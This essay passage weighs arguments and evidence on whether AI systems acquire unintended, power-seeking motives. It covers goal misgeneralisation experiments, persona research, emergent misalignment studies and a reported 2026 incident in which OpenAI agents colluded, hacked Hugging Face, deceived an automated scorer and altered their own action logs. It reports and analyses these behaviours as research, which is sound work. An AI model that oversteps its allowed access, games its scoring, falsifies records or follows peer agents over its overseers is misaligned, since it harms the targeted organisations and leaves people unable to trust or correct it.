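The key-collecting agent mentioned earlier comes from another experiment by Koch and colleagues. It needed a key for each chest but earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was nearly always worth picking up another key. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many keys it had. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports similar behaviour in mazes with at most three chests within reach, where an agent has no use for a fourth key.

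Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with shields. Their agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when a monster caught it without a shield, and received none for picking up shields. They trained one version in games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in games of 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained in games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not make this mistake.

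Ngo and colleagues argue that training could lead an advanced AI to want resources. They expect a system to learn the goals most consistently correlated with reward. Many real tasks require resources such as money or computing power, so training might repeatedly strengthen whatever part of the system pursues them. The system could then want resources even when they served no other purpose.

If this happened, an AI could seek power without working out that power was useful, so premise 4 of the argument for disempowerment could be true of an AI that never reasoned about its other goals. But training also rewards a system for using resources well, and developers can include tasks in which gathering too many lowers the score. The same process could also turn habits such as asking for permission into ends in themselves, if they coincided with reward often enough. Ngo and colleagues describe a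 plausible way for training to produce a desire for power, but they don't estimate how often it will.

### What a wrong goal adds to the argument about power

The argument about power applies to a wrongly learned goal as much as to an intended one. Clark notes that an AI's reason to resist being overruled comes from the goal it acquired, which can be an ordinary one.

Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes changes to computer programs. Its developers want useful changes, and a person clicks a "merge" button to accept each one. The AI learns to pursue the clicks, and for a long time the best way to get them is to write useful code. Then it becomes capable enough to copy itself secretly to other computers, steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider this exact story quite implausible but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

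In the story, misgeneralisation explains only the AI's goal. That goal must also include clicks far into the future, and the AI must be able to carry out long plans and predict that crime will work better than honest programming. The CoinRun agent had the wrong goal but none of these other features, so its error could not have led it to seek power. Many wrong goals would also be harmless in a more capable system. When Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, it learned to respond with a question before giving any answer. Given "6 + 2", it responded, "What's 6?" An AI with this habit would be annoying but would gain nothing from more power.

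### Does broader training solve the problem?

Thorstad accepts that goals will sometimes misgeneralise, but he argues that, as with people, these errors become rarer and less severe as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations. He notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to giving an AI the goal of disempowering humanity. He thinks a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to collect keys for their own sake. When he asked GPT-4o about this strategy, it answered that keys were worthless unless they opened chests.

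The experiments with coins and shields support him, because a little more variety in training largely removed the problem. Some results from language models support him too. After OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models to show beneficial traits in realistic conversations, the models also behaved better in situations unlike those in training and became harder to steer towards harm with hostile prompts or further training.

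But GPT-4o's answer shows only that it understood the game. Ngo and colleagues argue that understanding the intended goal does not make a system adopt it, because the training algorithm selects whatever scores well. The language-model agent described earlier is a small example of this kind of mistake. It had broad knowledge but still responded to a key after researchers had removed the locked door.

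Broader training also removes some misleading patterns more easily than others. If keys are useful in only one game, training on a hundred other games will weaken the link between keys and reward. But money or computing power may be useful in nearly every task, so adding more tasks could strengthen their link to reward. To weaken that link, developers would have to include enough tasks in which acquiring more money or computing power was pointless or harmful.

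Several recent experiments have tested language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a close equivalent of CoinRun. The researchers trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate for every question, but the models learned to favour the first position, and their behaviour also shifted on kinds of question they had not been trained on.

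Barzdukas and colleagues set up an experiment to watch this process in Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They first trained it to answer as either Alice, who answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, or Bob, who did the reverse. The model chose each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but it had learned to always act as Alice, so it refused them when they were labelled B.

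The result was similar with several other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. In another version, which used years as labels, training on tasks labelled 2025 did not help with those labelled 2026, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues put these flaws into the models deliberately, so the experiments show what is possible, not what ordinary training usually does. The researchers also suspect that more capable models will more readily notice the differences between training and real use, which could make their behaviour harder to control. If so, greater capability would not always reduce misgeneralisation in the way Thorstad expects.

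*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues (May 2026), tested whether the same examples can teach different values. Before the main training in how to behave, two models learned from documents about why they should prefer certain cheeses. One model's documents gave affordability as the reason, and the other's gave pro-American values. Both models were then trained on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese. According to Anthropic, each model generalised to the value in its own documents. So the examples alone did not determine which value the models learned, even though both had already read a great deal of human text. The experiment also offers a remedy, which is for developers to explain the reasons for the behaviour they want.

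The remedy may not always last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Training on documents about well-behaved AI made little difference in more realistic tests of conversations and agents. These results suggest that later training can remove unwanted lessons, which helps Thorstad's case, but it may also remove good ones.

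Training on good examples can also have unwanted effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites a study in which training models on a variety of beneficial values made them more sycophantic, or too ready to agree with people and flatter them. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates goal misgeneralisation to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour has much broader effects. These findings make it hard to argue that only very simple systems generalise in unintended ways. Still, flattery is very different from the indifference to human disempowerment that Thorstad thinks the argument requires.

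Language models go through several stages of training, and a goal from an early stage may survive the later ones. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this in 108 agents that learned to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents trained on one target and others on two in succession. The researchers then tested each agent with 276 pairs of objects, many unfamiliar, and recorded which object it reached first.

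The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in their training required this. A simple ranking of the objects, built from some of the pairs, correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as their colour, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Training on the same two targets in the opposite order could therefore produce quite different preferences.

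Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. Koch and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, and when they then offered it a yellow star or a red gem, it nearly always chose the star. Such biases can evidently differ between set-ups, so developers can't rely on a general rule about which features a system will learn to pursue. But Brown and Young also developed a method that accurately predicted their agents' preferences from the agents' training history. If researchers could do the same for language models, developers might foresee some of the goals that now surprise them.

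## Unforeseen motives in language models

The agents in mazes and simple games learned their aims from rewards alone. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can already imitate many characters, including cruel and ambitious ones, before it receives any rewards. Developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. If this training brings out or alters a character that has a particular motive, the model can acquire that motive even though nobody gave it as a goal.

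### From many characters to one assistant

Pre-training teaches a model to predict how a text continues. To predict what people will say or do, it helps to work out what they want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A convincing continuation has to take account of Linda's hopes and David's ambition. The researchers argue that models learn in this way to simulate real people, fictional characters and AIs from science fiction.

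Developers turn such a model into a chatbot by giving it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having it predict what the Assistant would say. Post-training, which follows pre-training, changes the Assistant's personality by reinforcing some replies and discouraging others. Anthropic describes the user as talking to a character in a story that the AI generates.

On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a model starts out treating the Assistant as almost certainly honest and competent, with a 1 per cent chance that it is careless and a 1 per cent chance that it is malicious. Suppose also that an honest programmer would slip a security flaw into a program 1 per cent of the time, a careless one 30 per cent and a malicious one 60 per cent. If the model treats training examples as evidence in the standard way, using Bayes' rule, two examples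 of flawed code are enough to reverse its view:

| Character | Before training | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 98% | 52% | 2% |
| Careless | 1% | 16% | 20% |
| Malicious | 1% | 32% | 78% |

If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters would probably have written it, and the examples would have had little effect. Real training is more gradual and takes many more examples. Marks and colleagues also think that treating all later training as this kind of updating goes too far.

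Marks and colleagues cite three odd results that fit the idea. One model read many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When researchers told it to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, said that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. In the third case, researchers wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued the thought with a goal of making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. They think the model took the goal from well-known stories about AI.

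Researchers have also looked for these characters inside models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that reflects how strongly the model is acting as the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant lies at one end of this direction, close to helpful, professional human characters, and the direction exists before post-training. Emotional conversations can push a model away from that end, and it then behaves less like the Assistant. This is good evidence that post-training reuses characters from pre-training, but it does not rule out other influences on what a model does.

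### Amodei's moderate argument

Amodei builds on this research to argue for a position between two extremes. He says models have already shown deception, blackmail and other behaviour their developers did not want. This is his reply to people at one extreme, who think an AI trained to follow instructions could not do anything dangerous unprompted, any more than a robot vacuum cleaner could.

The argument at the other extreme is that training makes power-seeking inevitable. On this view, a model practises many kinds of task, learns that gaining power helps with most of them, and generalises that lesson to the real world. Amodei objects that this assumes a single narrow goal. He also thinks it is very hard to predict from first principles how a model will generalise from millions of training environments, and writes that such predictions have repeatedly failed.

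His own argument has fewer steps. Models develop many strange behaviours, for many reasons. Some of these will be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models take on longer tasks, and some will be destructive. As models become more capable, the harm could extend from individuals to all of humanity. The argument does not depend on predicting which behaviour will cause the harm.

Amodei gives several examples of what might go wrong:

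- A model that has read many stories about AIs rebelling against humanity might come to expect the same of itself.
- It might take a moral idea to an extreme, and conclude that exterminating humanity is justified because people eat animals.
- It might conclude that it is in a video game that it can win only by defeating every other player.
- Training might give it a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person.

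He adds that a love of power could be a character trait. Some people enjoy the idea of being "evil masterminds" more than anything evil masterminds are trying to achieve, and an AI might pick up such a personality from fiction. Like a learned desire for resources, this would make premise 4 true without the AI reasoning about what power is useful for.

Amodei concludes that misalignment is neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles, but is a real risk with a measurable probability. He does not state that probability or give a way to calculate it. As in the older argument, an AI must pursue its motive coherently and persistently to threaten humanity, but in his account the motive may come from anywhere.

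thezvi regards this as an extremely modest claim. In his view, some AIs will by default become misaligned in ways that make them more successful, which is enough to make them dangerous. Amodei gives some support to this worry when he considers whether good AIs could keep bad ones in check. Companies use similar training methods and may rely on a small number of base models, so many AIs could go wrong in the same way at once.

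### From insecure code to praise for Nazis

Emergent misalignment is the best-known evidence that a motive can appear without anyone training for it. Jan Betley and colleagues released their first results in 2025, and a journal version followed in 2026. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they found the effect by accident. They fine-tuned (further trained) the finished GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a Python program and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them.

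The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, called for AI to enslave humans, and gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The second control is more informative because the code had the same kind of flaws but implied something different about the assistant who wrote it.

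Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that the flawed examples need not be code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

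Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini. This time the training used only a score, which was higher when the model's own answers were wrong, and gave it no examples of bad answers to copy. It too became broadly misaligned. A score carries very little information, so they suggest that the training drew on something the model already had. The model's written reasoning sometimes included references to taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

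To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training, then narrowed these to the 10 with the most control over misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which Marks and colleagues note is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour.

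In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis on four smaller open models. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42 per cent after training on good advice. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time. Strengthening features picked at random from those that had changed most almost never did this.

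Most of the features that caused misalignment involved pursuing power and control, and treating ethical limits as obstacles. One led a model to write, "One world, one people, all worshipping me". This fits Amodei's suggestion that a love of power could be part of a character. But the researchers chose which features to test partly by looking for themes such as manipulation and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training), so villainous themes were likely to be prominent in the results.

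Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. These experiments took place late in training, and earlier exposure may matter more. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave worse.

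### How deep the change goes

Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona account. It identified the relevant part of a model's internal activity before any harmful training, so the finding cannot simply be a description of the damage that training caused. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. If they are right, it may be misleading to say that the model has switched to a coherent villainous character.

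*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a simpler explanation, that narrow training weakens a model's safety training. An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against this as a full explanation. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before the harmful training, it gave misaligned answers only 7 per cent of the time, and only in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version was after the same training. Since this version had no safety training to weaken, something else must have kept it from being broadly misaligned before.

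The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the same model misaligned and then aligned again repeatedly. A motive this easy to reverse is unlikely to serve as the lasting goal that a takeover would require.

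But a model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers as a Python string, a format similar to the harmful training examples, 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.2 per cent.

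In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20 per cent of the total, contained poison. None of the model's answers to someone bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were. Training on good examples afterwards did not reliably solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples suppressed misalignment completely, but Dubiński and colleagues could still trigger it with programming cues after training on 10,000. They conclude that a model can learn quite different characters for different situations, and that developers may not know which details of a prompt will bring out the wrong one.

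### When cheating becomes a character trait

In these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the models harmful examples or rewarded wrong answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a similar change could also follow from reward hacking, which ordinary training can produce by accident. According to Amodei, the researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where it could. Claude learned to cheat, and then began behaving destructively in other ways. Amodei's explanation is that Claude had concluded it was a "bad person" and acted accordingly.

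The researchers then tried a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they asked the model to cheat whenever it could because this would help them understand the training environments. Amodei reports that this solved the problem of the wider bad behaviour, even though the instructions now encouraged cheating. Marks and colleagues compare the technique with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, whereas praise for real bullying teaches bullying. The reward for cheating stayed the same, so the technique's success is hard to explain if cheating had simply taught the model to pursue a high score by any means.

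Amodei uses this experiment to answer critics who say researchers trap models into behaving badly. He points out that the environments came from Anthropic's real training, and that developers may set similar traps for their models without realising it. If so, a developer could reward a seemingly minor fault, such as special-casing a software test, and thereby change the model's behaviour in situations that nobody was checking.

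We can generalise only so far from this result. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment, in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting prevented misalignment on the usual questions, but that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt could bring the bad behaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but did not disappear, when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the technique.

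### Preferences that nobody trained for

Emergent misalignment requires a narrow fault to trigger it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether models acquire consistent preferences during normal training. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave 23 models many pairs of these events and had them choose the one they preferred from each pair.

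Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers treated each event's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better such numbers predict a model's choices, the more consistent its preferences are.

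Larger models were more consistent. One test looked for circular preferences, like those of the agent that lost money by trading its clock. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

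Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to accept large changes to their own preferences, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument about keeping one's goals. But larger models also tended to strongly oppose gaining power by coercion, though some capable models were exceptions.

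The main criticism is that such preferences shift with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues accept that wording can matter, so they presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This keeps a tendency to choose the first option from distorting the ranking, but a model might still answer quite differently if it could decline to choose. They note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked outright. They treat its choices as the better guide to its values, but it isn't obvious whether its actions would follow those choices or its stated views.

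An alarming exchange rate between lives in different countries may reflect a mild preference combined with low sensitivity to the number of lives. The researchers assumed that the utility of N lives is a × ln(N) + b, so when a is small, utility rises little as the number of lives grows. If a were 0.2 for two countries, going from one life to ten would add only 0.46 to the utility. A utility gap of 0.46 between the countries would therefore appear as an exchange rate of ten to one.

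Even if the preferences are real, they fall far short of establishing premise 1. Consistent choices between pairs of events do not show that a model tries to bring about the events it prefers, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values. The study does weaken one form of the rival view, that language models are too muddled to have anything like a utility function. A model could learn a varied set of human-like values from text and also rank outcomes more consistently as it grows.

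### Restraint, malice and ambition

Human writing contains restraint as well as ambition. If post-training gives an AI a decent, professional character, it may dislike lying and coercion for their own sake, as many people do. As in the earlier calculation, these scruples could make attempting a takeover a bad choice for it even if success were certain. Such an AI would be a counterexample to the claim that any capable AI with goals of its own will disempower humanity.

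It is less clear how well this restraint would hold up in an AI with far more power than any person has had. Most people have never had a safe opportunity to take control of a country, so we can learn little from human writing about how they would behave if they did. Marks and colleagues also raise the problem that a human-like character may have human-like grievances. If the Assistant believed that people had made it work without its consent, the model might portray it as resentful and have it sabotage its developer.

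Emergent misalignment is also evidence that a model can be malicious without optimising for a goal. A model that recommends bank robbery to a stranger gains nothing by it, and there is no sign that the advice is part of a plan. But this evidence comes from conversations, and most of the answers in Vetter and colleagues' experiments were not misaligned even after harmful training. A model that is malicious a third of the time could do serious damage if it controlled something important, though to disempower humanity it would probably need to keep to its purpose for much longer.

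Marks and colleagues think harmful behaviour would be easier to recognise if it came from traits such as paranoia or megalomania, because developers know roughly what to look for and have plenty of human examples for comparison. An alien goal that training had created from nothing would be much harder to recognise.

### Whether reinforcement learning wears the character away

Pessimists reply that the human-like character is temporary. thezvi accepts that current AIs are psychologically complex, but sees this as a way of coping with limitations. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it" and act optimally, as people do when they become very skilled in some field. This comparison supports the claim that skill removes quirks from how someone does a task, but not that it removes their other values. A chess grandmaster who plays almost perfectly still has an ordinary personality away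 from the board.

A more detailed version of the reply concerns reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use to train models on long tasks by rewarding success. A model that starts out honest might gradually stretch its idea of honesty until honesty no longer gets in the way of success. Gathering resources to help its users might also become a goal in itself, as Ngo and colleagues describe. The model's character would still call itself helpful and honest, but its idea of those words would no longer restrain it. Byrnes's view that search will eventually outweigh imitation also supports this argument.

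Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human character. Marks and colleagues point to networks that reached superhuman skill at chess and Go without seeing any human games. They also describe how a language model might acquire a goal that none of its characters has. If developers rewarded it for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch between characters until it found one that held a user's attention. Each character would be sincere, but the switching would serve the model's goal of keeping the user engaged.

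The evidence on how much reinforcement learning changes language models is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn codes that were rare in their pre-training data, which suggests that later training mostly draws out existing abilities. They cite another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that reinforcement learning does more than select a character, because under enough training pressure a model's written reasoning becomes harder to read. That is a real change, but a character with good values could still produce reasoning that is hard to read.

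One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model likes and a harmful one it dislikes. When heads meant the task it liked, the model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while the same model before post-training usually gave the two results about equal chances. A model that only predicted text should not favour either side of a fair coin. Post-training had therefore also changed how the model wrote the user's lines, although the preference was harmless. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle whether anything other than the Assistant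 has goals.

They also report that the persona account did not seem to become a worse guide to models' behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. This is an impression from researchers who find the account useful, not a measurement. They expect further increases in post-training to create more opportunities for goals outside any persona. The risk may be greatest when an AI has no human character to imitate, for example when it runs hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings.

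The strongest evidence against the pessimists' reply comes from OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models with the same amount of reinforcement learning. One received only the standard training data. For the other, the researchers replaced 5 per cent of the data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit, and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

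The improvement also carried over between subjects. When the 5 per cent contained only conversations about health, the model cheated less on programming tasks and was less deceptive in its reasoning. When the researchers later trained models to give bad medical advice, the one previously trained on a range of beneficial traits kept more of its good behaviour. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen or erode good character, depending on what it rewards.

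Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test whether a small share of such data would be enough to protect a model through far more training on difficult tasks, the case that worries the pessimists. Their results also suggest that "character" explains only part of a model's behaviour. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated, averaging about 0.1 on a scale where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models in the same order. Scores for beneficial traits rose steadily from o3 to GPT-5.5, but one of the weaker traits in recent models was still willingness to accept correction, which people would most need if some other part of a model's character turned out to be wrong.

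## What AI agents did in the incidents and tests of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking skill. The companies recorded what the agents did, sometimes over several days, and much of the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. These records are better evidence about motives than answers to survey questions, because the agents had real tasks and their actions affected real systems.

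Three explanations of the agents' behaviour lead to different predictions. An agent might seek power because power helps with its task. It might have learned the wrong goal in training, such as getting a passing score. Or it might have social or character-like motives unrelated to its task.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power is a means to the task | The agent gathers access, money or information that might help, and stops when they no longer help | It keeps gathering them when they have no further use |
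| The agent learned to want a passing score | It cheats, and hides the cheating from whatever awards the score | It gives up a good chance of passing |
| The agent has social or character-like motives | It helps or obeys others at its own expense, refuses on moral grounds, or enjoys control | It does nothing that its task or score does not call for |

More than one explanation can apply to the same agent. An agent that wants a passing score and can plan ahead will also seek access as a means to that score.

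### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account.

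The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and was told that other methods would not count. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw does not give an attacker enough access.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

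The agent that started the main message board had an impossible task and was asking for help. Within hours, the agents on the board could work out the correct answer to any task without doing the hacking the test was meant to measure. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would check how they had found each answer, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted their answers at once and received full marks.

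This mistake is strong evidence that the agents wanted a passing score. They already had the correct answers but kept working because they thought they would get no credit for them. The mistake also makes the attack a real case of the misguided power-seeking that Taylor describes, since breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour, and most of the agents gave several.

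| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

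About 60 per cent of the agents sought access mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly to find solutions or records. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely, but both reasons are consistent with the agents seeking access as a means to a passing score.

The agents' interest in infrastructure and exploration is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Many agents had no definite idea of how the attack would help them, but sought resources and information that might be useful later. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the agents did many things for "instrumental convergence-type reasons". Her example is their efforts to get better internet access, which they described as a general capability that could help the whole group.

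An agent might also gather resources out of habit, because doing so had often earned rewards in training. In their written reasoning, the agents discussed what they could use the access for, which suggests planning. But training had rewarded some similar behaviour, so habit probably contributed too.

### Risking failure to help other agents

Wanting a passing score does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments to learn about the scorer, even though these could make them fail their own tasks and would give useful information only to others. One experiment required an agent to disable the program it was supposed to attack, with no way to restore it if the experiment failed.

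Many of the volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer they were not supposed to have and expected the scorer to fail them for it. One such agent still had a large budget for more work and worried about giving up its chance. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. When a third agent pressed it to keep its word because the results would help hundreds of others, it apparently went ahead, citing fairness.

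This behaviour requires little concern for others. Suppose an agent values its own pass at 1 and another agent's pass at w. Running an experiment would eliminate its remaining 2 per cent chance of passing, but would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The expected loss is 0.02 and the expected gain is 3w, so the agent should volunteer if w is above about 0.007. If it had a 50 per cent chance of passing, w would have to be above about 0.17.

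Cotra says that the agents' altruism was not absolute, and that they would accept a loss for a large benefit to the group but not for a small one. The agents' decisions roughly follow this pattern. For example, the agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment decided not to carry out an ambitious version itself, because it thought the risk to its own task outweighed the small amount the others would learn.

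Still, w has to be above zero. An agent that cared only about its own score and thought it was certain to fail would have had no reason to help anyone. Yet agents freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents did not seem to free-ride on others' work.

This is the best evidence in the incident for a social motive, but that motive need not be human-like affection or loyalty. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggests that earlier training may have given groups of agents a shared reward, so that each learned to value the others' success. The agents may instead have learned to want passing scores in general, whether their own or those of other copies of the same model. Either would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, and we cannot tell from the records which explanation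 is right.

### Scruples, pressure and indifference to people

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One explained why it would carry on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its reasons were about the task and conformity with its peers, and it did not present the attack as worth doing for its own sake.

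A few agents held back. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to request access, but first asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get round security), and the agent obeyed. These scruples are hard to explain if every agent was a pure consequentialist, though Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

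One agent could also lead another to drop its objections. OpenAI describes an agent that objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued when another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. The second agent had no authority to give permission, so the episode looks more like misplaced obedience than a calculation about the task.

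The agents paid very little attention to people. In a search of all their transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, and none of those agents tried to. They also found little reasoning about deceiving people. Many agents aimed to alter the records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contained altered entries, but the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. The altered entries the researchers noticed were all obvious, small-scale tests.

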